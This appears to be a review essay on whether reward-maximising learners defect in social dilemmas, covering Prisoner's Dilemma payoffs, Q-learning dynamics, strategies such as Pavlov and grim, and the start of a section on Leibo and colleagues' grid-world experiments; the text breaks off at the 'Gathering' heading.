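# Do reward-maximising learners defect? Evidence from sequential social dilemmas and language-model agents

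## Social dilemmas, independent learners and the claim about defection

In a social dilemma, everyone does better if all cooperate than if nobody does, yet each participant has a reason not to cooperate. Overfishing is the standard example. Each boat gains by catching more fish, but if they all do, they ruin the fishery for everyone. Economists, biologists and political scientists have studied such problems in people, firms and animals for decades. Computer scientists have since put learning programs in the same position and set each one to maximise its own reward. The programs often end up defecting, which means taking the selfish option at the group's expense. How strong this tendency is and what it depends on now matters in practice, because AI systems with different owners are beginning to deal with one another.

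Social dilemmas are a type of mixed-motive setting, in which agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) places these settings between games of pure common interest, where whatever helps one agent helps the rest, and games of pure conflict such as chess, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Pure conflict is rare. Of the 144 distinct games in which two players have two options each and only their ranking of the outcomes counts, the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player nearly always gives some pair a reason to work together, if only against the third.

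### Payoffs, greed and fear

In the simplest social dilemmas two players choose once, at the same moment, between cooperating (C) and defecting (D). Four numbers then fix the game. R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, and P is the punishment each gets when both defect. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, a DeepMind paper that moved the subject from payoff tables into simulated worlds, count a game as a social dilemma when the payoffs meet four conditions, in a formulation they take from Michael Macy and Andreas Flache:

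- R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S: mutual cooperation beats cooperating with a defector.
- 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

The condition on 2R is the least obvious. It ensures that always cooperating is the best choice for the pair. If R were 3, S were 0 and T were 7, two players who took turns defecting against a cooperating partner would average 3.5 each, more than the 3 they would get by always cooperating.

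Greed and fear are labels for differences between numbers, and nobody needs to feel anything for them to apply. Greed is what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator, T − R. Fear is what a player saves by defecting on a defector, P − S. In the Prisoner's Dilemma both are positive. With R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, the game looks like this, the row player's payoff coming first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
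|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 4 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Each player therefore gains one point by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect they get 2 points in total instead of the 6 they would get if both cooperated.

In Chicken (R = 3, S = 1, T = 4, P = 0), greed is the only motive to defect. Mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, so a player who expects the other to defect does better by cooperating. In Stag Hunt (R = 4, S = 0, T = 3, P = 1), fear is the only motive, because a player who trusts the other to cooperate gains nothing by defecting. Selfishness alone therefore does not determine the outcome, even in games this simple. Two entirely selfish players can settle on mutual cooperation in Stag Hunt if each trusts the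 other to cooperate.

### What a reward-maximising learner is

Reinforcement learning produces behaviour by trial and error. At each step, a program called the agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that links observations to actions. A learning algorithm, rather than a programmer, adjusts the policy over thousands or millions of steps so that actions that led to high reward become more frequent.

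The algorithm aims at more than the next reward. Its target is the return, the sum of all the rewards to come, in which later rewards count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much weight an agent gives to future rewards, so a higher γ makes the agent more patient. At γ = 0.99, the default in the experiments of Leibo and colleagues, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one, compared with almost nothing at γ = 0.9.

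Those experiments used a form of Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that will follow from action a in situation s. After each step it compares the estimate with what has just happened, and moves it part of the way:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the surprise, which is the reward r just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new situation s′, minus the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one to keep exploring. Leibo and colleagues used a deep Q-network, in which a neural network stores the estimates.

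The only quantity in that update that comes from outside the agent's own estimates is r, the agent's own payoff. An agent is "outcome-maximising" or "reward-maximising" here if that payoff is its only training signal. The signal has no term for the other player's welfare, for fairness or for keeping a promise, and none for hurting a rival or finishing ahead of one. If such an agent cooperates or attacks, it does so because that behaviour has earned it reward. This definition excludes most language models as people now use them, since their training draws on human writing and human feedback, so evidence about them needs separate treatment.

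A different assumption is that the agent is an independent learner, which treats its co-players, the other agents in the game, as part of the environment. But the co-players are learning too, so an action that earned a high reward early in training may earn a low one later. The independent learner registers this only as a change in the environment. Leibo and colleagues call the assumption a kind of bounded rationality, because the agents do not reason about one another's learning. An independent learner with some record of past moves can discover that cooperation tends to follow cooperation, but it cannot work out that its own defection now is teaching the co-player to defect later.

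Selfishness and independence are separate assumptions, though people often treat them as one. An agent can be entirely selfish and still take account of how its behaviour changes what others learn. When two selfish independent learners end in mutual defection, the cause may be selfishness, independence, or both, and an experiment that never varies them separately cannot show which.

### Sometimes, by default, or always

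People discussing these agents tend to conflate three claims: that reward-maximising learners sometimes defect on one another, that they defect by default, and that they must defect.

One sound experiment is enough to establish that reward-maximising learners sometimes defect. The experiment has to confirm that the payoffs form the social dilemma its designer intended, and that the agents are defecting rather than failing to learn the game. A low joint score doesn't prove defection by itself, because agents that share a goal can also fail to reach it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "miscoordination" for that failure. Leibo and colleagues checked the payoffs by playing trained policies against each other and testing the average returns against the four conditions above. They call a game that meets the conditions a sequential social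 dilemma, one in which cooperating and defecting are whole policies instead of single moves. Their agents learned to defect in some versions of such games, which shows that such learners can defect.

The claim that reward-maximising learners must defect is universal, so it needs a proof, and a single counterexample would refute it. It is closest to true in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. Defecting there scores one point more whatever the other player does, and a learner that tries both options against a partner that ignores its choices will discover this advantage. Even in this case, as Hammond and colleagues recount, some decision theorists hold that an agent facing a near copy of itself should cooperate because the copy will probably choose the same way.

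The universal claim fails when the players meet repeatedly. Dafoe and colleagues point out that the one-shot game has no cooperative Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone), while the infinitely repeated game with discounting does. The payoffs above show why if the partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and afterwards copying the other player's last move. Permanent cooperation against this partner earns 3 in every round, a return of 3/(1 − γ). Permanent defection earns 4 once and then 1 in every later round, a return of 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation earns more whenever γ is greater than one third, and above that threshold no other strategy does better against tit-for-tat. An agent that successfully maximises its own payoff will therefore cooperate with this partner. This does not establish that a simple learner will find that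 strategy, or that it will ever meet such a partner.

This can change if both players know which round is the last. Each then has a reason to defect in that round, then in the one before, and so on back to the first. Dafoe and colleagues add that this reasoning reaches the first round only if the players' knowledge of each other's knowledge has at least as many layers as the game has rounds. Anyone claiming that reward-maximising learners "must defect" would therefore have to specify a class of learners, a game and a horizon, and prove the claim for that combination.

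The claim that reward-maximisers defect by default is more interesting but much harder to test, because it is about frequency. A test needs a range of settings that were not chosen for their tendency to produce defection, a count of how often learners end up defecting across that range, and an argument that the range resembles the situations of interest. The published games are not enough on their own, because researchers have an obvious reason to build games in which something goes wrong. In *Escaping the State of Nature*, a Harvard undergraduate thesis, Long (2019) makes a typical version of the claim, that standard independent learners "often fail" to reach long-term cooperation. Long limits this to unstable environments with short-term incentives to defect. The claim is reasonable under those conditions, but it no longer describes a default.

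"Default" can also mean either the most frequent outcome or the behaviour that is easiest to learn. Leibo and colleagues use the second meaning, and they find that the default differs from game to game. In their apple-gathering game, cooperation is easier to learn because collecting apples peacefully is simpler than aiming at a rival to knock it out. In their hunting game, defection is easier because hunting alone is the simpler task. Yet the gathering agents learned to attack when apples were scarce, which shows that agents can learn the harder policy if the reward is high enough.

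Patience also has no uniform effect on cooperation. It can discourage defection that would bring later retaliation, but encourage defection that would bring later rewards. In the tit-for-tat calculation, a higher discount factor favours cooperation because a patient agent gives more weight to future retaliation. Hammond and colleagues accordingly list greater concern for future rewards among the dispositions that improve cooperation. Leibo and colleagues found the reverse in both of their games, where agents with higher discount factors defected more readily. Their likely explanation for the gathering game is that attacking brings no immediate reward but lets the attacker collect apples without interference later, so a patient agent is more willing to attack.

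### Why the answer matters to cooperative AI

Dafoe and colleagues proposed cooperative AI in 2020 as a research programme to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. It takes the agents' preferences as given. They contrast it with alignment work, which deals with the "vertical" relationship between one person and a machine meant to do what that person intends. Cooperative AI is mainly about the "horizontal" relationship between several parties whose wishes all count, where problems would remain even if everyone had a perfectly obedient assistant.

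They argued in 2020 that machine learning had focused too much on zero-sum games and should turn to social dilemmas, where trust and commitment matter. By a rough keyword count, about 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers and 4 per cent in other multi-agent research. In their main example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players already know everything about the game. Better understanding or more communication would therefore not help them, but a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other cooperates would.

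Experiments with learning agents play almost no part in that argument. Dafoe and colleagues cite the 2017 paper only in passing, as an example of research on cooperation among artificial agents. Their case rests on how common mixed motives are and on game-theoretic results about commitment, so it would hold even if reward-maximisers cooperated more often than not. The evidence on defection can still change how urgent the programme is and the choice of remedies.

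The 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, is closer to a list of dangers. It defines conflict as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that lies off the Pareto frontier, meaning that some agent could do better without another doing worse. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma counts as conflict under this definition, but one player exploiting the other does not, because any move away from the 4–0 outcome would leave the exploiter worse off. The definition covers shared losses, so unfairness has to be measured separately.

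Hammond and colleagues argue that making each agent loyal to its own user will not prevent conflict where the users' interests diverge. They give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. They also expect more capable agents to miscoordinate less, but conflict may get worse because a more capable agent can pursue a selfish incentive further.

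Hammond and colleagues use the experiments on learning agents more directly than the 2020 paper did. In a case study of language-model agents that share a resource and often exhaust it, they say the findings "align with earlier work on sequential social dilemmas", and they cite Leibo and colleagues. The findings do resemble that work, but only loosely. The 2017 games had two players, and the apples grew back on a fixed timer however many the agents took, so no agent could exhaust the supply. Leibo and colleagues mentioned renewable resources only as something one could model. They also did not demonstrate the cascade that Hammond and colleagues describe, in which one agent's overuse provokes the others to take more. Joel Leibo co-wrote all three papers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

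Hammond and colleagues are more guarded about remedies. They list several methods that have raised cooperation among small reinforcement learners, including payments between agents, changes to agents' rewards, and learning rules that account for an agent's effect on other learners. As of early 2025, they saw no real transfer of the incentive-based and learning-based methods to language-model agents. They also doubt that remedies that depend on changing agents' objectives, or on giving every agent the same learning algorithm, will help much when rival companies build the agents separately and each wants its own to win.

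## Repeated matrix games: why simple learners defect, and when they do not

A matrix game is one that a payoff table describes completely, like the Prisoner's Dilemma above. When two learners play one repeatedly, a researcher can work out by hand what pushes each towards defection, then run the game for a hundred thousand rounds to check. Despite this pressure, some pairs reach stable cooperation even when both start by always defecting, while others defect permanently.

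### The pull towards defection

Take two learners with no record of past rounds. Each one's policy is then a single number, its probability of cooperating: p for the first learner and q for its co-player. The first learner's expected payoff per round is

V = pqR + p(1 − q)S + (1 − p)qT + (1 − p)(1 − q)P

A learner that improves by small steps moves p in whichever direction raises V. The slope of V in p gives that direction:

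dV/dp = q(R − T) + (1 − q)(S − P)

The slope is the negative of a weighted sum of greed (T − R) and fear (P − S), with greed weighted by how often the co-player cooperates and fear by how often it defects. Both are positive in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the slope is negative for every q. With the standard numbers (R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1), it is exactly −1 whatever the co-player does. The learner lowers p until it never cooperates, and the co-player, facing the same payoffs, does the same with q.

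The slope omits each learner's effect on the other. With the same numbers, V rises by 3 as q goes from 0 to 1. When both learners move from full cooperation to full defection, each therefore gains 1 point from its own change and loses 3 from the co-player's, but an independent learner never connects the gain with the loss.

The same formula gives different results in other social dilemmas. In the Stag Hunt of the previous section, the slope is 2q − 1, so two learners that both start by cooperating more than half the time reach full cooperation. In Chicken, it is 1 − 2q, so a learner moves towards cooperation when its co-player mostly defects. Learners move towards defection from every starting point only when greed and fear are both present.

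### Strategies that can last

The derivation assumes that q does not respond to p. That assumption fails once players can react to earlier moves. The harshest reaction is the grim strategy, which cooperates until the first defection and then defects for ever. The earlier comparison for tit-for-tat carries over to grim, because both strategies answer permanent defection in the same way. For any payoffs, cooperation does at least as well when R/(1 − γ) ≥ T + γP/(1 − γ), which simplifies to

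γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

which is 1/3 with the standard numbers.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium above that threshold, because a player gains nothing by cooperating alone with a permanent defector. Sufficiently patient players can therefore settle into either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and the question is which one they learn.

Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, identified the strategies that two learners with one round of memory could both settle on. A round has four possible outcomes, and a strategy specifies a move after each, so there are 16 deterministic strategies. They checked whether each strategy is the best reply to itself after all four outcomes, including those that would occur only by mistake. Three strategies pass this test over a range of discount factors. The table shows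 these three with tit-for-tat and gives the thresholds for the standard payoffs.

| Strategy | After both cooperate | After only the co-player defects | After only the player itself defects | After both defect | Best reply to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | At every γ |
| Grim | C | D | D | D | γ > 1/3 |
| Pavlov | C | D | D | C | γ > 1/2 |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D | Only at exactly γ = 1/3 |

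Pavlov, also called "win-stay, lose-shift", repeats its last move after a good payoff (R or T) and switches after a bad one (S or P). If one of two cooperating Pavlov players defects, both defect in the next round and cooperate in the one after. The defector gets T and then P instead of R twice, so defecting leaves it worse off when γ(R − P) > T − R. This punishment is milder than grim's, so it deters only more patient players.

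Tit-for-tat fails, even though the earlier calculation found no better reply to it above γ = 1/3. That calculation assumed that neither player had defected yet. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they then take turns defecting for ever, since each copies the other's last move. Above γ = 1/3, either of them would earn more by cooperating instead.

Grim passes the test, but two grim players who are already defecting will keep defecting, exactly as two permanent defectors would. Of the three equilibria, only Pavlov returns such a pair to cooperation.

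Usui and Ueda's players take turns learning. One finds its best reply while the other's strategy stays fixed, and then they swap. Their list shows where learning could stop, but it doesn't predict where two learners will go when both adjust at once.

### Q-learning against a moving target

*A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-agent Q-learning* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2006) sets out the conditions under which Q-learning has been proven to find the best policy. The learner must store its estimates in a table, keep trying every action in every situation, and reduce its learning rate at a suitable pace. The environment must be a Markov decision process, in which payoffs and the next situation depend, by fixed rules, only on the present situation and the agent's own action.

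A co-player that is also learning breaks the last condition, because its changing behaviour changes what each action earns. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call Q-learning "misspecified" in a game because it estimates one value for each of the learner's own actions, although the payoff also depends on the co-player's action. Q-learning would find the best reply if the co-player's strategy were fixed, but it is not guaranteed to converge when everyone is learning.

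When most reinforcement learning research concerned single agents, Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, argued that Q-learning suits repeated play against an unknown opponent because it needs no model of the environment and can learn during play. The early experiments that Waltman and Kaymak review had mixed results. In one study of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Q-learners without memory always learned to defect, and a second study reported much the same. In a generalised version of the game, learners mostly defected but sometimes cooperated. Learners with memory cooperated most of the time in another experiment, though its game lacked some features of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In Waltman and Kaymak's own earlier simulation of firms choosing how much to produce, Q-learners partly cooperated at the customers' expense.

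There was an argument for expecting memoryless Q-learners to defect. If two of them converge, neither is changing any more, so each faces a stationary environment, in which Q-learning finds the best reply. Two strategies that are best replies to each other form a Nash equilibrium, and without memory the only Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection. Cooperation between memoryless learners should therefore be impossible.

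Waltman and Kaymak proved that it is possible in a simple case. Each learner has a learning rate of 1 and ignores future payoffs, so its estimate for an action is the last payoff that action earned. Both learners start out cooperating, with estimates of 3 for cooperation and 1 for defection. If one defects by accident, it earns 4 and defects again, while its partner earns 0 and switches to defection. Within a few rounds, both hold estimates of 0 for cooperation and 1 for defection. If only one of them then cooperates by accident, it earns 0 and nothing lasting changes. They return to cooperation only if both happen to cooperate in the same round, when each earns 3.

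One accident is enough to end mutual cooperation, but ending mutual defection takes two at once. If accidents are equally likely regardless of the estimated loss, the pair will spend nearly all its time defecting. But Waltman and Kaymak's theorem concerns Boltzmann exploration, under which an action becomes exponentially less likely the further its estimate falls below the best one. The gap between the estimates is R − P during mutual cooperation and P − S during mutual defection. As exploration approaches zero, the pair settles on cooperation if R − P > 2(P − S) and on defection if the inequality is reversed. With the standard payoffs, both sides equal 2, which is the border between the two outcomes. The pair cooperates if the sucker's payoff is raised from 0 to 0.5 and defects if it is lowered to −0.5.

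The argument fails here because the learners never stop learning. Each keeps overwriting its estimates with the latest payoff, and the actions settle without the learner ever measuring what defection would earn against a partner that keeps cooperating. A learning rate of 1 is unrealistic, but in Waltman and Kaymak's experiments the results held up well when they relaxed the assumptions.

### Cycles and traps without memory

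Banchio and Mantegazza found something similar with more ordinary settings. In their game, two players each hold two dollars and can put the money into a pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 before the players share it equally. Mutual cooperation pays each player 2g and mutual defection pays each 2. If only one contributes, the contributor gets g and the other gets 2 + g. Defecting earns 2 − g more whatever the other player does, so the game is always a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the gain from defecting shrinks as g grows. At g = 1.5 it is the standard game in different units.

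Their memoryless Q-learners explored 10 per cent of the time and started with value estimates higher than anything the game could yield. The pairs settled on defection when g was low, but when g was high they cooperated much of the time, in irregular cycles that continued to the end of the 100,000-round runs.

The cycles arise because a Q-learner updates only its estimate for the action it has just taken. While both players cooperate, an occasional experiment with defection earns 2 + g, which raises the estimate for defection. Eventually that estimate passes the one for cooperation, and one player starts defecting. The other soon earns more by defecting too, and joint defection pays only 2. Both now defect nearly every round, so the estimate for defection drops fast. They rarely try cooperation, so its estimate stays close to where it was when the partner was cooperating. Cooperation soon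 looks better again, and both players return to it at nearly the same time. Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling". Neither player is rewarding or punishing the other, since neither has any record of what the other did.

They also proved when it can happen, using a continuous-time approximation in which both learners start with identical estimates. If the exploration rate is at or above 1 − √((2 − g)/g), every pair ends in defection. Below that limit, a pair can also end in a cooperative regime, in which the players cooperate at least half the time. Which regime a pair reaches depends on the starting estimates. The limit is about 0.42 for the standard game and just under 0.1 for g = 1.1.

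Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, studied pairs that start on the wrong side of that divide. His learners were also memoryless, and began with a slightly higher estimate for defection than for cooperation. He ran 90 simulations of 10,000 rounds for each combination of learning rate α and exploration rate ε. In each cell below, the first figure is the probability that the pair ever left mutual defection, and the second is the share of all rounds in which the players cooperated, derived from their average payoff.

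| | ε = 0.025 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **α = 0.1** | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 1% |
| **α = 0.3** | 0%, 0% | 20%, 6% | 86%, 4% |
| **α = 0.5** | 4%, 2% | 92%, 16% | 100%, 7% |

The slowest learners never escaped mutual defection. The fastest nearly always did at moderate exploration rates, but they cooperated in at most 18 per cent of rounds under any setting, because whatever helps a pair leave mutual defection also helps it return. As in Waltman and Kaymak's proof, a player who cooperates alone does worse and raises the other's estimate of the value of defecting, so a pair escapes only when both players try cooperating at the same time.

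Compte gives two reasons to doubt that selfishness explains the trap. He first paired a single Q-learner with a fixed program that plays a slow, random form of tit-for-tat. With Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of R = 2, S = 0.5, T = 2.5 and P = 1, always cooperating with this program earns about 1.75 per round in the long run. The Q-learner, which could not observe whether the program was in its friendly or hostile phase, earned between 1.07 and 1.26, so it was defecting against its own interest even without a second learner in the game.

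The other reason is that a small bias towards cooperation can raise a player's own returns. Compte let a player choose cooperation even when its estimated value was a few per cent lower than that of defection. Against an ordinary Q-learner, a player with a 4 per cent bias averaged 1.45 per round, compared with 1.16 without the bias. A company interested only in its own returns would install the biased version. Much of the defection in these simulations therefore comes from learners that maximise reward poorly because they treat the short-run effect of an action as its long-run value.

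### Learners with one round of memory

Cooperation between memoryless learners results from estimation error and is not supported by any strategy in the game-theoretic sense. A learner that remembers one round can keep separate estimates for each outcome of the previous round, so it can play strategies like grim and Pavlov.

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that Q-learners can get from permanent defection to Pavlov. They study self-play in a strict form, where both players act from one shared table of estimates. The simplest version of the theorem has no exploration, and its steps are easy to trace with the standard payoffs and γ = 0.6. Defecting for ever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, and cooperating for ever is worth 7.5. Suppose the initial estimates are these:

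| Previous round | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 3.5 | 4 |
| Both cooperated | 6 | 7 |

Defection has the higher estimate in both rows, so the players begin by defecting. Each round of mutual defection gives a reward of 1, and the estimate of 4 falls towards its true value of 2.5. When it drops below 3.5, cooperation becomes the preferred reply to mutual defection, so both players cooperate.

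The players do not keep cooperating at first, because after mutual cooperation their estimate for defecting is still 7. For a while they alternate between cooperating and defecting, an intermediate policy called "lose-shift". Alternating lowers the estimate of 7, and once it falls below 6 the players also cooperate after mutual cooperation. They have then learned the Pavlov policy and cooperate in every round, and the estimate for doing so rises towards 7.5.

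The starting values have to be "optimistic" for this to work. With these numbers, the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection must start between 2.5 and about 4.4, and the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation between about 4.4 and 7.5. If the first estimate starts below 2.5, defection never looks worse than cooperation and the pair defects for good. In the simulations of Bertrand and colleagues, breaking any one of their conditions was enough to stop the agents from learning Pavlov.

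The result depends heavily on self-play. Two players that share one table and do not explore always make the same move, so neither exploits the other and the payoffs T and S never occur. This removes greed and fear, the only incentives to defect, from the learners' experience. A second theorem allows exploration, so one player occasionally exploits the other. It shows that the pair reaches either Pavlov or lose-shift with high probability if the exploration and learning rates are small enough. Lose-shift is a weaker result than Pavlov because the players alternate between cooperation and defection, and so cooperate only half the time.

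Bertrand and colleagues also trained a small neural network in place of the table. It played 500 iterations against a random opponent, which taught it always to defect. It then played itself, with exploration falling from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, and learned to play Pavlov after about 6,000 iterations. They have no proof for two learners with separate tables, but they cite simulations by Wolfram Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn in which such pairs still cooperate "most of the time", mainly by playing Pavlov, while moving between several strategies.

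Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated pairs of Q-learners with one round of memory across a wide range of payoffs and discount factors. He counted a pair as cooperative only if its strategies restored cooperation after mutual defection and never let one player exploit the other repeatedly. Grim was an equilibrium in every game he considered, but in part of that range the pairs mostly defected. Meeting the discount threshold derived above therefore does not ensure that learners cooperate.

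### What decides the outcome

Schaefer's explanation for the gap centres on the sucker's payoff, S. A learner receives S on the way to a cooperative equilibrium, but a player already in one never does, so S does not appear in the grim or Pavlov thresholds. Suppose a player must choose between grim and permanent defection without knowing which its co-player uses. With the standard numbers and γ = 0.5, grim is the better choice only if the chance that the co-player is also grim is above one in two. At γ = 0.9, this break-even chance falls to one in eighteen. A lower S raises it. Schaefer measures how strongly a game of this kind pulls players towards each of the two strategies, and finds that Q-learners begin to cooperate when the ratio of the two pulls reaches a critical value.

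This also helps to reconcile the experiments. The games look different on paper, but shifting and stretching all the payoffs of a game together leaves a Q-learner's choices unchanged if its estimates shift and stretch with them. The games can therefore share one scale, on which mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection pays 1:

| Game | T | S | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard example | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
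| Bertrand and colleagues; Banchio and Mantegazza at g = 1.8 | 3.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Compte, two learners | 4 | −2 | 1 | 3 |

Some of the apparent disagreement about whether Q-learners cooperate comes from differences in payoffs. The simulations that illustrate the theorem about Pavlov use a Prisoner's Dilemma with a quarter of the standard temptation, while Compte's traps appear in one with three times the standard fear. The slope is −0.25 in the first game and as steep as −3 in the second.

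Starting values matter most when exploration is rare. They determine the outcome in the proof for self-play without exploration, and in Compte's slow learners, which never left the state they began in. Schaefer held exploration at a constant rate between 1 and 10 per cent, and found the same border between cooperation and defection for optimistic and pessimistic starting values. Steady exploration probably gives a pair enough chances to move away from bad starting values, at least when the learners have memory.

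More exploration can help or hurt cooperation. A memoryless pair stuck in defection can escape only by exploring, but exploration also causes accidental defections in a pair that is already cooperating. In the simulations of Bertrand and colleagues, an exploration rate of 0.2 eliminated cooperation altogether, because Pavlov is no longer a good reply to a partner that makes so many mistakes.

Over a very long run, ordinary exploration favours defection among memoryless learners. In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, Xu and Zhao (2024) analysed a class of competition games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma. They show that two learners can cooperate forever if neither explores. If both explore at a small constant rate, regardless of how bad an action looks, only the state in which both prefer the Nash action (defection, in the Prisoner's Dilemma) survives in the long run. The time needed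 to reach that state grows faster than exponentially as the discount factor rises. Exploration itself causes the delay, because random trials of unprofitable actions keep raising value estimates that earlier play had lowered.

This result need not conflict with the lasting cycles of Banchio and Mantegazza, because the two proofs take different limits. Banchio and Mantegazza let the learning steps shrink towards zero while exploration stays fixed, whereas Xu and Zhao let exploration shrink while the step size stays fixed. A simulation has nonzero steps and exploration and runs for a finite number of rounds, so neither theorem alone predicts its outcome. In practice, how long the learners take to reach their long-run behaviour may matter more than what that behaviour is.

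The learning rate has no uniform effect either. Fast learning let Compte's pairs escape mutual defection, while Bertrand and colleagues' guarantee of cooperation requires slow learning. Xu and Zhao find that, with a high discount factor, as the learning rate rises, the time until cooperation collapses falls, then grows, then falls again. A simulation at one learning rate is therefore weak evidence about what happens at another.

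How a learner updates its estimates has a more consistent effect. Banchio and Mantegazza, and also Xu and Zhao, consider memoryless learners that update their estimates for all actions at the same speed, using what the untaken actions would have earned. Cooperation disappears because these learners register the advantage of defection in every round, as in the slope formula. Better information about immediate payoffs therefore makes memoryless learners defect more. Cooperation through Pavlov or grim does not depend on errors about immediate payoffs, because each strategy is the best reply to itself when players are patient enough.

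These studies don't establish how often learners defect "by default", because most of them choose one family of payoffs and vary a few settings. Schaefer's study comes closest to the broad sweep that a claim about defaults would need, and it finds both cooperation and defection over large ranges of settings. It also finds that human cooperation rates across laboratory experiments on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma correlate at above 0.8 with those of Q-learners under similar conditions, so these learners broadly defect in games where people also tend to defect.

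### When cooperating is a single button press

All of these learners choose between two actions, one of which the researcher has defined in advance as cooperation. Cooperating takes no more skill than defecting. Two learners that act at random each cooperate half the time, so they cooperate together in a quarter of rounds, and each quickly collects evidence about the reward for joint cooperation.

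Matrix games treat cooperating as a single action, which can make it easier to learn than it would be in a richer environment. The escape routes from defection described by Compte and by Waltman and Kaymak depend on both learners happening to cooperate in the same round. If cooperating took each learner fifty well-chosen steps, random exploration would almost never produce it. Defecting can also be the harder skill, as it was in the gathering game of Leibo and colleagues. A payoff table does not show how hard either policy is to learn, so it cannot show whether a learner that ends up cooperating has weighed up defection or has never become good at it.

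Punishment is also easy in a matrix game with memory, because each player observes perfectly what the co-player did in the last round, which is information both grim and Pavlov need. In a fishery, a skipper with a small catch may not know whether a neighbour took too much or the fish moved elsewhere. With many boats, a skipper who retaliates by overfishing also hurts those who held back. The guarantees for learners with memory cover two-player games in which each player knows the co-player's last move.

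## Gathering and Wolfpack: two-player experiments in a grid world

Leibo and colleagues wanted agents to learn how to cooperate or defect while also learning which to do. They list several features of real dilemmas that a payoff table leaves out. Real dilemmas unfold over time, and cooperation comes in degrees. Each party can partly see what the other is starting to do and adjust, but nobody sees the whole situation. "Cooperate" and "defect" also describe whole courses of behaviour rather than single choices. A fishing crew, for example, decides each day where to go and how long to stay, and only the season's record shows whether it overfished.

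### From actions to policies

Their model is a Markov game with two players. In each state, the players' joint action determines both rewards and the next state. Each player sees only part of the state. Let V₁(π₁, π₂) be the discounted return that player 1 can expect, from a given starting state, when the players follow policies π₁ and π₂. With one cooperating policy πC and one defecting policy πD, four such returns replace the four payoffs of a matrix game:

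- R = V₁(πC, πC)
- S = V₁(πC, πD)
- T = V₁(πD, πC)
- P = V₁(πD, πD)

A sequential social dilemma consists of a Markov game and two non-overlapping sets of policies, ΠC for cooperation and ΠD for defection. The returns from these policies must meet the four conditions of a social dilemma from at least some starting states. A matrix game is a Markov game with a single state that both players see in full.

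To sort policies into cooperating and defecting sets, a researcher picks a measure of behaviour, such as aggressiveness, and two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperating, those above the upper one count as defecting, and those in between belong to neither set. The same game could therefore count as a dilemma under one choice of measure and thresholds but not under another.

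*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the definition to any number of players but keeps the two labelled sets. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) avoids labels by using the price of anarchy, usually defined as the highest total return the players could reach divided by their total in the worst Nash equilibrium. A ratio above 1 marks a dilemma. But equilibria are hard to find in complex Markov games, and the ratio can also exceed 1 in a pure coordination game, where nobody gains at anyone else's expense.

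### The empirical payoff matrix

Nobody can calculate these returns by hand for neural networks that play a thousand-step game. Leibo and colleagues estimated them in five steps:

1. Train pairs of agents in many versions of the game, some of which favour cooperation and some defection.
2. Sort the resulting policies into cooperators and defectors.
3. Draw a cooperating and a defecting policy for each player, and play them against each other for an episode.
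4. Repeat with new draws until the average return in each of the four cells settles.
5. Test the averages against the four conditions, and classify the game by its greed and fear.

They did this separately for each version of the game. The policies are fixed at this stage, so the matrix describes a hypothetical one-off choice between two already trained policies. The agents never faced that choice in training, where they adjusted single actions within a long episode.

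### Gathering

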